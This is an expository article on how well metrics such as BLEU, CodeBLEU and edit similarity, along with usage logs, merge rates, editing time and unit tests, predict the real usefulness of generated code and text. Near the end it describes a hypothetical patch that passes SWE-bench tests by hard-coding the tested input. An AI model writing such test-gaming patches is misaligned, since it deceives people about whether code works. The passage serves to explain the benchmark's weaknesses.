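Studies of recent models still find that correct and incorrect programs get overlapping scores, as Chen and colleagues did in 2021. In *CONCUR* (2026), researchers tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on concurrent programs, which carry out several tasks at once. Correct programs had a median CodeBLEU of 0.536, but many incorrect ones scored about the same and some scored higher. Most models averaged between 0.45 and 0.58, and two older open models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, averaged 0.47 to 0.50 despite very low pass rates. CodeBLEU did better in *PROBE* (2026), another benchmark, where its scores broadly followed correctness when the researchers compared whole models, though they warn that it may penalise correct programs with an unusual structure.

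### How large a difference in scores matters

In *Out of the BLEU* (2022), Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues tested six metrics on models that differed widely in quality. Their main dataset, CoNaLa, consists of questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and most of the answers are a single line of Python. Sixteen programmers (the paper's introduction gives twelve) graded five models' answers to 472 questions without knowing who or what had written them. A grade of 4 meant that the code solved the problem, 3 that it needed a slight change, and 1 that it would be easier to start from scratch. Each answer received about 4.5 grades on average.

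In the table, all scores run from 0 to 100. ChrF is the metric that counts shared character sequences.

| Model | Programmers' grade | BLEU | CodeBLEU | RUBY | ROUGE-L | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7 | 12.4 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 36.5 | 17.5 |
| tranX | 26.7 | 28.6 | 33.0 | 43.5 | 49.2 | 28.3 |
| tranX with more training data | 35.2 | 31.5 | 34.1 | 44.8 | 51.5 | 31.1 |
| The same, with reranked answers | 40.1 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 46.3 | 52.8 | 32.7 |
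| Codex | 59.9 | 33.0 | 46.6 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 42.8 |

Codex and the best tranX model had practically the same BLEU score, although programmers graded Codex 20 points higher. The tranX models had been trained on CoNaLa's answers, while Codex saw only three of them as examples. GPT-3 was at the same disadvantage on ROUGE against summarisers that had been trained on the reference summaries. Codex did score higher than the best tranX model on CodeBLEU and RUBY, but the baseline and the first tranX model had nearly the same RUBY score, even though programmers graded the tranX model three times as high.

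Five models make only ten pairs, too few to show how large a difference in scores has to be to match the programmers' grades. The researchers therefore made artificial models by replacing between 1% and 30% of one model's worst-graded answers with the best-graded answers from other models, or doing the reverse. This gave them more than 3,000 pairs. For each pair, they tested whether the metric and the programmers' grades showed a significant difference, and in which direction. The next table gives the share of pairs in which the two disagreed.

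| Difference between two models' scores | BLEU | CodeBLEU | RUBY | ROUGE-L | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant, 2 to 5 points | 15.1% | 9.4% | 21.0% | 12.0% | 16.2% |
| Significant, 5 to 10 points | 12.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Significant, over 10 points | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Not significant | 85.5% | 80.9% | 85.9% | 72.0% | 64.7% |
| All pairs | 18.0% | 16.5% | 19.2% | 10.7% | 8.5% |

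No metric met the researchers' target of being right at least 95% of the time for differences between 2 and 5 points. They concluded that a claim of improvement on CoNaLa needs a gap of at least five points. That threshold is too lenient for BLEU, which was still wrong on about 12% of pairs 5 to 10 points apart. Of the two metrics designed for code, CodeBLEU disagreed with the programmers slightly less often than BLEU overall, and RUBY slightly more often. ROUGE-L and ChrF, which were designed for ordinary text, did better than both, with ChrF the best. One-line programs have little structure for CodeBLEU and RUBY to compare, which may partly explain their results.

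The "not significant" row probably makes the metrics look worse than they are. The researchers built the artificial models by swapping in answers with better or worse grades, so the grades within a pair were bound to differ.

The researchers repeated the study on longer programs that describe cards from the game Hearthstone, where nearly every program has the same outline. CodeBLEU disagreed with the graders in 62.5% of pairs, BLEU in 45.1% and ROUGE-L in 20.9%. For this dataset they recommend a score gap of at least two points, but BLEU was still wrong in about a quarter of the pairs with larger gaps. They had only two real models to start from, and the graders could not reliably tell which was better.

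Evtikhiev and colleagues also point out that an average BLEU score can hide how many answers are usable. When asked to join a list of strings, the baseline model wrote code that creates a set with the wrong letters in it, and that code had a BLEU score of 48. If one model gave only answers like that, each scoring 50, and another scored 100 on half its answers and 0 on the rest, both would average 50. But a programmer could use half of the second model's answers unchanged and none of the first model's.

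### Programmers also value code that fails

A program that needs one small repair can fail unit tests just as a useless one does. Evtikhiev and colleagues illustrate this with a request to remove the `None` (missing) values from a dictionary `d`. An answer that keeps an item only `if v` fails because it also removes zeros and empty strings, but a programmer could fix it in seconds. The answer `list(d.values())` also fails, and it does not filter the values at all. A programmer would much prefer the first answer.

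Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, measured how much this matters. They recruited 49 professional programmers from a large technology company, then excluded three who had worked unusually fast and done worse than chance at judging whether code was correct. The remaining 46 gave 552 ratings of 290 programs, which five models, including three versions of Codex, had written for 60 HumanEval problems.

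For each problem, a participant saw the task, its unit tests, the reference solution and one model's program. The participant first judged whether the two programs were equivalent, without knowing which came from the model. After learning which one did, the participant rated from 1 to 5 how useful the generated code would be as a starting point. The top rating meant they would definitely accept it. Finally, the participant said how much effort the code would take to correct.

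Programmers' ratings of the code's value correlated at 0.94 with their ratings of effort saved and at 0.87 with their ratings of accuracy, so they seemed to care at least as much about how easily they could fix the code as about whether it was already right. The same person answered all the questions about a program in a row, which probably raised both correlations.

The researchers compared these ratings with three automatic measures: whether the program passed its tests, its BLEU score, and its edit similarity to the reference. Edit similarity converts the Levenshtein distance, a count of single-character edits, into a score between 0 and 1:

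edit similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text

The plus version gets 0.96 because it differs from the 24-character reference by one character. The correct sorting version gets about 0.2.

| Automatic measure | Correlation with programmers' ratings of value |
|---|---|
| Passing the tests | 0.62 |
| Edit similarity | 0.48 |
| BLEU | 0.36 |
| Passing and edit similarity combined | 0.70 |

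Passing the tests was the single measure that best matched programmers' ratings. Of the 77 programs that passed, programmers rated only two below 3 ("somewhat useful"). But they also gave 3 or more to 90 of the 213 programs that failed (42%). They usually gave low ratings to failed programs that were unlike the reference, but their ratings of failed programs that resembled it varied widely.

The combined measure adds the two signals and stops at 1:

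combined = min(1, pass + edit similarity)

Here "pass" is 1 if the code passes the unit tests and 0 if it fails. Working code always gets full marks, however unusual it is, and failing code gets partial credit for resembling the reference. The sorting version gets 1 and the plus version gets 0.96. This ranks them correctly, but the small gap makes sense only if the programmer is sure to notice the wrong sign.

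The participants could see the reference on the screen and compare the two programs line by line. Someone who asks an assistant for code has no reference, so they must discover that the plus version is wrong before they can make the one-character repair. The study therefore probably understates the effort of fixing code that looks right and overstates how well similarity to the reference predicts value.

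For the largest Codex model, test results and edit similarity agreed on about 70% of programs, so a random sample would have contained few conflicts. Dibia and colleagues deliberately took a third of their problems from those where that model's code passed but looked unlike the reference, and another third from those where it failed but looked similar. This was a good way to find out which measure programmers agree with when the two conflict. But the sample contained more near misses than usual, so the 42% does not estimate how much failing code programmers value in everyday work.

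The study's participants estimated the effort of editing the code but did not edit any. 59% of them had never used an AI programming assistant, and the tasks were short, self-contained functions. Logs from tools such as Copilot record what programmers do with suggestions in their own projects, where a maintainer may also reject code that passes every test.

Edit similarity predicted the programmers' estimates of effort less well (0.48) than passing the tests did (0.62), which surprised the researchers. A likely reason is that edit similarity measures the distance to one particular solution, while a programmer only has to reach the nearest correct one, which for the sorting version is the code itself.

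### Comments and descriptions

Programmers also use generated text about code, such as review comments that point out problems in a proposed change before the project accepts it. For *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 5,164 comments that four tools had written on 1,291 changes. Three of the researchers graded each comment from 1 (unrelated to the human reviewer's comment) to 5 (identical to it).

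For individual outputs, Spearman's ρ with these grades was 0.22 for BLEU and 0.25 for ROUGE. One reviewer wrote "We don't need super here", and a tool generated "Unnecessary call to super". The graders gave the tool's comment a 4, but its BLEU score was 17.5 out of 100. Another reviewer wrote "swallow?", a complaint about code that silently ignores an error. A tool generated "stringbuilder?", which is unrelated, and got a BLEU score of 70.7 because the question mark matched.

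The low correlation has a second cause. About 91% of the comments got the lowest grade, and so many ties limit how high ρ can go. For a metric that gives every comment a different score, the maximum is

√(1 − Σf³)

where f is the share of comments with each grade. Here that is about 0.50, even for a metric that puts every comment in perfect order. BLEU's 0.22 is therefore a little under half of what was possible. A metric that compares the meanings of the two comments through a language model's representations reached 0.38. Two LLM judges reached 0.47 and 0.49, but they gave grades on the same five-point scale, so their scores had ties too and this limit does not apply to them.

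These grades also measured resemblance rather than usefulness, so a tool's comment that pointed out a real bug the human reviewer had missed would get a 1.

In *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) measured the quality of short descriptions of what code does separately from their similarity to a reference. Thirty professional Java programmers each rated descriptions of 210 pieces of code. They judged one description for accuracy, completeness and conciseness, then saw a second one and judged how similar the two were. One description came from a model, and the other was the reference from the original project.

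BLEU had a correlation of 0.72 with perceived similarity, but only 0.45 with accuracy, 0.48 with completeness and 0.31 with conciseness. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.80 with similarity and 0.51 with accuracy. Both metrics measured similarity fairly well, but similarity was a poor guide to accuracy. Part of the problem was that, on average, the programmers rated the references as less accurate than the model's descriptions, though more complete.

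### When tests can't run

Researchers now mostly rely on tests to evaluate code itself. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes pass@k as the de facto standard. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses pass@k as its main measure and also reports CodeBLEU and ROUGE-L to show how close the code is to the reference. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) also puts test results first, because models can get high similarity scores with code that does not compile.

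But *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) points out that measures such as pass@k can't be applied to problems that come without test cases. Someone has to write the tests for each new language and task, and a function from a real project may need the rest of the project to run. Running generated code is also a security risk, so Chen and colleagues built an isolated environment to stop Codex's programs from altering the host computer or sending data out of it. Developers also learn little from tests when a weak model fails nearly all of them, even if its code is improving.

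Dibia and colleagues think edit similarity is a reasonable substitute in such cases. They acknowledge that it fails when a problem has very different correct solutions, but expect this to be fairly rare because programmers prefer conventional code and models learn from what programmers write. That is plausible for routine functions but less convincing for larger tasks, which the study did not test and which can be organised in more ways.

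*David vs. Goliath* (2025) examines a case closer to one where similarity scores are needed. Models wrote programs in Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes, and experts rated the results. Across the dataset, edit similarity followed the experts' ratings significantly better than BLEU did. Combining edit similarity with the share of programs that compiled ranked the models better still. The metrics had little predictive power for individual files.

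If developers must use a similarity score for code, BLEU is a poor choice. ChrF did better than BLEU on CoNaLa, and edit similarity did better in both the HumanEval and Scenic studies. Both compare characters, so they give partial credit for a near match. In a seven-token line, every run of four tokens includes the fourth, so a single error there can reduce BLEU to zero.

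## Accepted, edited and rejected: records from real use

The programmers who rated HumanEval solutions never had to use the code, whereas a bad suggestion at work wastes people's time. Software companies log many of the decisions people make about suggestions, but most of these logs contain no BLEU or ROUGE scores, because a half-written file has no reference text to compare a suggestion with. The logs therefore mainly help explain what makes people accept a text. A few studies, of translations, clinical notes and descriptions of code changes, also compare overlap scores with what people preferred or how much they edited.

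### GitHub Copilot's logs

For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 people using Copilot's free preview for their everyday programming. They matched 2,047 replies to four weeks of usage logs. Respondents rated twelve statements from 1 to 5, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into one productivity score.

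| Logged event | Average per user |
|---|---|
| Moments when a suggestion might have been appropriate | 13,085 |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 |
| Accepted and completely unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 |

Users accepted 27% of the Copilot suggestions they saw. Ten minutes later, about three quarters of the accepted suggestions were "mostly unchanged", meaning that the edit distance between the suggestion and the code in the file was below 33%. Just under half were still exactly as Copilot wrote them.

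The researchers expected survival to be the better sign of a useful tool, since a developer who accepts a wrong suggestion wastes time reading and then deleting it. They correlated each measure with the productivity score using Pearson's r.

| Measure | Correlation with reported productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.22 |
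| Completely unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.17 |
| Accepted characters per hour | 0.16 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of suggestions accepted | 0.04 |
| Completely unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of suggestions accepted | 0.00 |

The acceptance rate came first, but the second and third measures also depend on it, because a suggestion can survive only if someone accepts it. The measures in the last two rows isolate survival, and they have almost no relation to how productive people felt. Ziegler and colleagues propose that a flawed suggestion can be a useful template, while a perfect but obvious line only saves a few keystrokes. An overlap score would rank the perfect line above the flawed one.

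The strongest correlation, 0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in reported productivity (0.24² ≈ 0.06). The survey measured perceived productivity, and its respondents accepted slightly more suggestions than other users did.

Ziegler and colleagues also cite Visual Studio IntelliCode, which suggests the method a programmer might call next. The correct call was among its top five suggestions 90% of the time in offline tests, but only 70% of the time in real use. The offline test, like BLEU, checks a suggestion against a known answer. This case suits such a test better than most, because a single method call has far fewer acceptable alternatives than a paragraph or a whole function.

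### Acceptance and time saved

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how fast people worked as well as what they accepted. Its 243 participants, 80% of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. Each participant worked with no model, with suggestions in the editor, or with a chat window. The models received the task descriptions only if participants typed them in, much as an assistant at work has no direct access to what a programmer intends.

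| | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 34B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task, compared with no model | 10 s longer | 64 s shorter | 78 s shorter |
| Editor suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat responses from which people copied code | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness rating out of 10 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

Participants without a model took about 400 seconds per task. Those with CodeLlama 34B were faster than those with the 7B model, but they accepted fewer suggestions and rated their model as less helpful. They complained that its editor suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat answers took about ten seconds to arrive, twice as long as the other models' answers. Problems like these can lower acceptance rates without slowing people's work much.

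This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Only the time saved with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and the difference between 5% and 9% acceptance was not. The number of tasks people completed did not differ significantly under any condition.

People tended to work faster with models that scored higher on benchmarks, but with diminishing returns. As a chat model, CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than the 7B version on HumanEval, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with a confidence interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. GPT-4o users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5 users, though the researchers added the GPT-4o group later and did not assign people to it at random.

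Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B survived more often than those from the 7B model, and those two models also saved more time, though this compares only three models. The result does not necessarily contradict the Copilot study, which found that survival was a poor predictor of how productive people felt, because feeling productive is different from working faster.

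### What moves the acceptance rate

Participants in the RealHumanEval study accepted 11.3% of suggestions, compared with 27% for Copilot's users, but this difference is weak evidence about the models. Suggestions in the study appeared whenever someone stopped typing for two seconds, and people were 3 to 10 times more likely to accept one they had requested by pressing a key. A tool that showed suggestions only on request would have a higher acceptance rate with the same model.

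Copilot's acceptance rate was higher for JavaScript and Python than for TypeScript. Users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. When Ziegler and colleagues separated the effect of the hour from that of users' habits, the hour mattered little. People who mostly programmed in the evening or at weekends accepted a larger share of suggestions, and users in general accepted a smaller share when working outside their usual times.

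Suggestion length can distort the acceptance rate. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a developer could raise the rate by cutting suggestions in half. Suppose a tool shows four suggestions and a user accepts one, for a rate of 25%. If the tool instead shows each suggestion in two parts, the user accepts both halves of the good one and rejects the first half of each of the other three, so their second halves never appear. The rate rises to 2 out of 5, or 40%, even though the user ends up with the same code.

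Showing fewer suggestions can also raise the acceptance rate. *Don't Complete It!* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a small model that predicts, before the large one runs, whether a completion is likely to be good. Turning down 20% of requests raised the acceptance rate from 27.4% to 33.0%. For every 100 requests, that works out to about 26 accepted suggestions from the 80 that remain, compared with 27 when none are turned down. Developers benefit from having fewer bad suggestions to read, but the code they get is no better.

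JetBrains, which makes programming editors, tested such filters on its own users. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the editors showed only 31% of the completions the model generated, and users accepted 31% of those. In randomised tests with Java, Python and Kotlin programmers, a filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48% in relative terms. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, but the groups had at most 151 users each and the falls were not statistically significant. A second model, which decided when to request a completion, went to about 1,700 Kotlin users. Acceptance rose by 2.7%, but the share of completed code fell by 2.4%, which the acceptance rate alone would not have shown. Both changes were significant.

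A log also can't show what users would have done with the completions that the filter hid. To train a new filter, JetBrains has to switch off the old one for some users, because otherwise the training data would contain only suggestions that the old filter let through. Microsoft's translation records had the same gap, since raters normally saw translations only from new models with improved BLEU scores.

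An accepted suggestion may be wrong. Mozannar and colleagues note that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it with the editor's syntax highlighting, then delete it or put off checking it.

### Changes proposed by coding agents

Since 2025, many developers have handed whole tasks to coding agents, programs that edit a project, run its tests and submit the result as a pull request (a proposal to add changes to the shared code). A maintainer then merges or closes the request, a weightier decision than accepting an autocomplete suggestion.

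Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 pull requests that five agents had made on the code-hosting site GitHub up to 22 June 2025, and named the dataset AIDev. The comparison below covers 7,122 of these, from projects with at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks), and 6,628 human pull requests from the same projects. The last column leaves out requests that were still open.

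| Author | Merged | Closed without merging | Merged, as a share of closed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% |

Maintainers merged a smaller share of pull requests from each agent than from people. For documentation, however, the merge rates for Codex (88.6%) and Claude Code (85.7%) were higher than for people (76.5%). Li and colleagues contrast the overall rates with results on SWE-bench Verified, a test set of real GitHub issues, of which the best systems were already solving more than 70%. The tasks differ, so the gap does not prove that maintainers reject working code. Maintainers would have to review the benchmark solutions to show whether they do.

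These figures go out of date quickly and depend heavily on which requests researchers count. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 932,791 pull requests up to 1 August 2025, and other researchers have calculated very different rates from it. Copilot's rate is 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) but 68.0% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which counted only closed requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) looked only at bug fixes, excluded Codex, and found that maintainers had closed 46.41% of the fixes without merging them.

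Differences between projects can reverse a comparison of acceptance rates. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined changes to the files that configure servers and networks. Maintainers merged 78.9% of human requests and 87.4% of agent requests that did not disclose the agent. Within the same repository, however, these undisclosed agent requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human requests, and requests that disclosed an agent were 10.4 points less likely.

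An invented example shows how both results can hold. Project P merges 95% of changes from people and 92% from agents, while project Q merges 70% and 65%, so agents do worse in each project. If people send 20 changes to P and 80 to Q, and agents send 90 to P and 10 to Q, the overall merge rate is 75% for people and 89% for agents. Agents have the higher overall rate only because they send most of their changes to P, where changes are more likely to be merged.

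Merge rates also depend on who does the merging. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's fixes for slow code in the same projects. A third party approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. Approved requests were merged at almost the same rate, 95% for agents and 96% for people. Of the requests without approval, 61% of people's were merged, usually by the author, compared with 12% of agents'. In one project, airbyte, reviewers approved 72 of 169 agent requests and only 17 of 162 human ones, yet 42% of the agent requests were merged and 94% of the human ones.

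Merging does not guarantee that anyone read the code. Li and colleagues found no explicit review for 58.2% of agent pull requests and 75.3% of human ones. Maintainers merged half of the accepted Codex requests within 18 minutes.

Many reasons for rejection are unrelated to wording. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which researchers read agents' rejected pull requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, because they duplicated other work, or because the project no longer built or passed its tests. Larger changes were also less likely to be merged. A duplicate that repeats, token for token, a fix the project has already merged would have a BLEU score of 1 with that fix as the reference, but the maintainer would be right to close it.

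### A translation test at Booking.com

The travel site Booking.com needed translations of hotel descriptions that it could show to customers. For *Toward a full-scale neural machine translation in production* (2017), Levin, Dhanuka and colleagues trained English–German systems on 1 million to 10 million sentences. Two professional translators then scored each system on 200 sentences for fluency and how much of the meaning it kept.

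The translators clearly rated the system trained on 10 million sentences highest, but it did not have the best BLEU score. If the company had looked only at BLEU, it could have concluded that the extra data were not worth the cost. The test covers five systems and one language pair, so it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

Levin and colleagues also describe errors that hurt the business far more than they lower BLEU. One system turned a 55-minute drive into a 5-minute one. A system could also translate "Parking is available" as a promise of free parking, which costs the company much more than a grammatical mistake. They built a separate check for such cases. One classifier labels the English sentence, another labels the German one, and the check flags the pair if the labels differ. It needs no reference translation, so it can run on text that nobody has translated before.

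### How long clinicians spend editing notes

Doctors write a note after each consultation, and a program can draft it from a recording. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) proposes that, for such a program to be adopted, correcting a draft should take less time than writing a note from scratch. Editing time is therefore more directly relevant than a rating to whether the program would be used.

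*Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis et al., 2022) tested which automatic scores correlate with editing time. Five clinicians listened to 57 mock consultations and took their own notes. For each consultation, they then corrected five draft notes, four written by models and one by the consulting doctor, without knowing that one was human. They spent an average of 136 seconds editing a generated note and 97 seconds editing a doctor's.

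The table gives output-level Spearman correlations between each metric and editing time, using three references. The researchers reversed the sign where necessary, so a higher number always means the metric is a better guide to editing time.

| Metric | Reference: consulting doctor's note | Reference: the draft after editing | Reference: the clinician's own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
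| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

Levenshtein distance, which counts character edits, did best in every column. The middle column overstates how well every metric does, because the reference there is the edited draft, which doesn't exist until the editing that the metrics are supposed to predict is finished. The first column is closer to ordinary practice, and there BLEU and ROUGE did worse than the number of sentences in the draft, which correlated with editing time at 0.41. Even the first column's results are probably too high, because the doctor's note used as the reference was also one of the five drafts and so matched itself perfectly.

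An overlap score can work here partly because the target is fairly definite. The editor has to turn the draft into a correct record of the facts from the consultation. Much of that work is typing, and Levenshtein distance counts every missing character. Editing time correlated at 0.78 with the number of omitted facts and at 0.60 with the number of incorrect statements, probably because adding a missing sentence takes longer than deleting a wrong one.

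Editing time is a total, while BLEU and ROUGE are ratios. Suppose a 20-word draft and a 200-word draft each share half their words with their references. They can have the same ROUGE score, but the 200-word draft will take much longer to fix.

Levenshtein distance is still a rough guide. The clinicians agreed only moderately on which notes took longest (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54), and the ten models were fine-tuned systems of a kind that developers have since replaced. The clinicians also had time to listen to each consultation, so they could find a false statement. A doctor who skims a draft between patients might miss it and spend no time correcting it. Dibia's programmers only estimated the effort of fixing code, and their estimates tracked test results more closely than edit similarity did. Levenshtein distance's advantage may therefore not carry over to texts in which one small change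 decides whether the text is correct.

Counting single characters also overstates the effort some edits take. If an editor moves a paragraph, Levenshtein distance counts it as deleted and retyped, although cutting and pasting takes seconds. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) proposes a distance that treats blocks of text as units, and reports that it tracks people's editing times better than traditional metrics do.

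### Commit messages that nobody edits

When programmers save a set of changes to a project, they add a short description called a commit message. JetBrains offers to write this message and records how much programmers edit it. In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Commit Message Generation*, Tsvetkov, Eliseeva and colleagues (2024) asked which metric best predicts, before a new model is released, how much users will edit its messages.

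The company does not keep the edited messages, for privacy reasons, so eleven researchers and doctoral students edited messages by GPT-4 for 15 sets of changes until they were good enough to publish. This gave 57 pairs of drafts and edited versions, and a language model produced 599 more in the same style. The study measured the editing effort for each draft as the average edit distance to all its own edited versions. It then scored the draft with each metric against edited versions of other drafts for the same changes, which, like an ordinary reference, did not start from the draft being scored. The eleven editors had all worked on the same draft for each set of changes, so the other drafts came from the language model.

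Edit distance had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with editing effort. BLEU's correlation was −0.17, which was not statistically significant, and ROUGE-L's was −0.26. A perfect score for these two metrics would be −1, because more overlap should mean less editing. In earlier research, the best version of BLEU had a correlation of 0.62 with people's ratings of commit messages on a five-point scale. A metric can therefore correlate fairly well with ratings but only weakly with editing effort.

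Some of edit distance's success comes from length. GPT-4's drafts averaged 636 characters and the experts' versions 282, so turning one into the other takes at least 354 edits on average, whichever edited version serves as the reference. A longer draft therefore raises both the predicted and the actual distance. With edit similarity, which divides by length, the correlation shrank to −0.36. Tsvetkov and colleagues therefore recommend edit distance where drafts are much longer than people want, and warn that a terser model might give different results.

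The researchers looked at a month of logs from PyCharm, the company's Python editor, to check that their experts resembled real users. Users had left 78% of the generated messages unedited, and all of these came from a third of the users. The researchers removed these messages before comparing the distributions, because the messages may have been good, or the users may not have cared enough about commit messages to check them.

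## Tests of the task itself and review by experts

Before a tool is released and usage logs exist, developers can test whether a generated text does its job, which researchers call task-based (or extrinsic) evaluation. They can ask someone to answer questions from a summary, run a program's unit tests, or ask an expert whether a client would pay for a design. These tests don't count shared words, so they don't penalize a good paraphrase. But people may still reject a text that passes, a problem researchers have studied most closely for code.

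### What readers can do with a summary

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, gave graduate students news articles or summaries of them and measured how well and how quickly they answered four questions about an article, chose which of 11 topic tags applied to it, and rated how similar two articles were from 1 to 4. Each of these three tasks used 100 articles or pairs in ten versions: the full text, a human reference summary, and summaries by eight systems, all cut to about the same length. No student saw two versions of the same article.

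The table shows results for only some of the versions. The questions were written from the full articles, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched a correct answer. The similarity column gives Spearman's ρ between the students' ratings and the correct ratings.

| What the student read | Questions: correct, time | Tags: correct, time | Similarity: ρ, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 51%, 212 s | 88%, 73 s | 0.62, 38 s |
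| Reference summary | 27%, 83 s | 91%, 34 s | 0.71, 20 s |
| BRIO | 31%, 90 s | 90%, 26 s | 0.70, 21 s |
| T0 | 26%, 99 s | 89%, 29 s | 0.71, 21 s |
| GPT-3 | 20%, 84 s | 90%, 29 s | 0.67, 21 s |
| The article's first sentences | 25%, 84 s | 88%, 31 s | 0.45, 23 s |

Summaries saved a lot of time on every task. Students who read them chose tags about as well as those who read the full article, but answered only about half as many questions correctly. Pu and colleagues suggest that people need less information to make an overall judgement than to answer a specific question, and that the extra detail in an article may even make the overall judgement harder.

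They also computed system-level Pearson correlations between 14 automatic metrics and the students' results, using the eight systems.

| Metric | Questions written from the reference | Questions written from the article | Tags | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BLEU | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.21 | −0.08 |

With eight systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 95% level, so only the correlations in the first two columns are significant. ROUGE was a good guide to whether a summary would help someone answer factual questions. The fine-tuned systems tended to include names, dates and numbers, which were the subject of the questions and also occur in the references. The correlations were much lower for individual summaries.

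ROUGE's failure on tags is less certain, because the eight systems' scores ranged only from 87.7% to 90.4%. With 100 articles and 11 tags, the best and worst systems were 29 decisions apart out of 1,100, so much of their order may be chance, which no metric could predict. On similarity the systems differed far more, with ρ between 0.45 and 0.71, and ROUGE still tracked those differences poorly.

Faults in a reference can also distort task-based tests. When the questions came from the reference summaries, students who had read the whole article got only 32% of the questions exactly right, while those who had read the reference got 54%. Some of the article readers' answers were correct according to the article but counted as wrong because they did not appear in the reference.

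Which system looks best depends on the task. Of the eight systems, GPT-3 came first on the tagging task and second to last on question answering. Goyal's news readers clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries to those by BRIO and T0, but Pu's students answered more questions using the BRIO and T0 summaries. Pu and colleagues did not ask the students which summary they would choose to read, so the experiment can't show which of the three tasks, if any, predicts that choice. Question answering would be a better test for a lawyer who relies on a summary for facts than for a commuter deciding which article to open.

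### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Programmers have a more natural task-based test, because a program either does what they need or doesn't. SWE-bench Verified runs unit tests on changes to real projects. Its 500 issues, mostly bug reports, come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The procedure below follows *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark on new models.

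A model receives an issue description and the project's code from before the issue was fixed. It can run commands and edit files, and its final changes form a patch. Software then runs two groups of tests on the patched code. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. "Pass-to-pass" tests already pass on the old code and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else.

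Suppose a project's `spread` function should return the difference between a list's largest and smallest numbers but adds them instead, as in the earlier example. A user reports that 3, 8 and 5 give 11. The fail-to-pass test checks that these numbers now give 5, and the pass-to-pass test checks that 0, 4 and 9 still give 9. Replacing the plus sign with a minus passes both tests. The sorting version also passes both, despite its BLEU score of zero. But a patch that returns 5 whenever the largest number is 8, and otherwise leaves the mistake in place, passes them too.

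Good tests rule out most such tricks. Software developers, 93 in all, checked a larger collection to produce the "Verified" set, and three of them reviewed each issue for a clear description and fair tests. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the remaining issues are still wrong, ambiguous or impossible to solve.

### Whether maintainers would merge patches that pass

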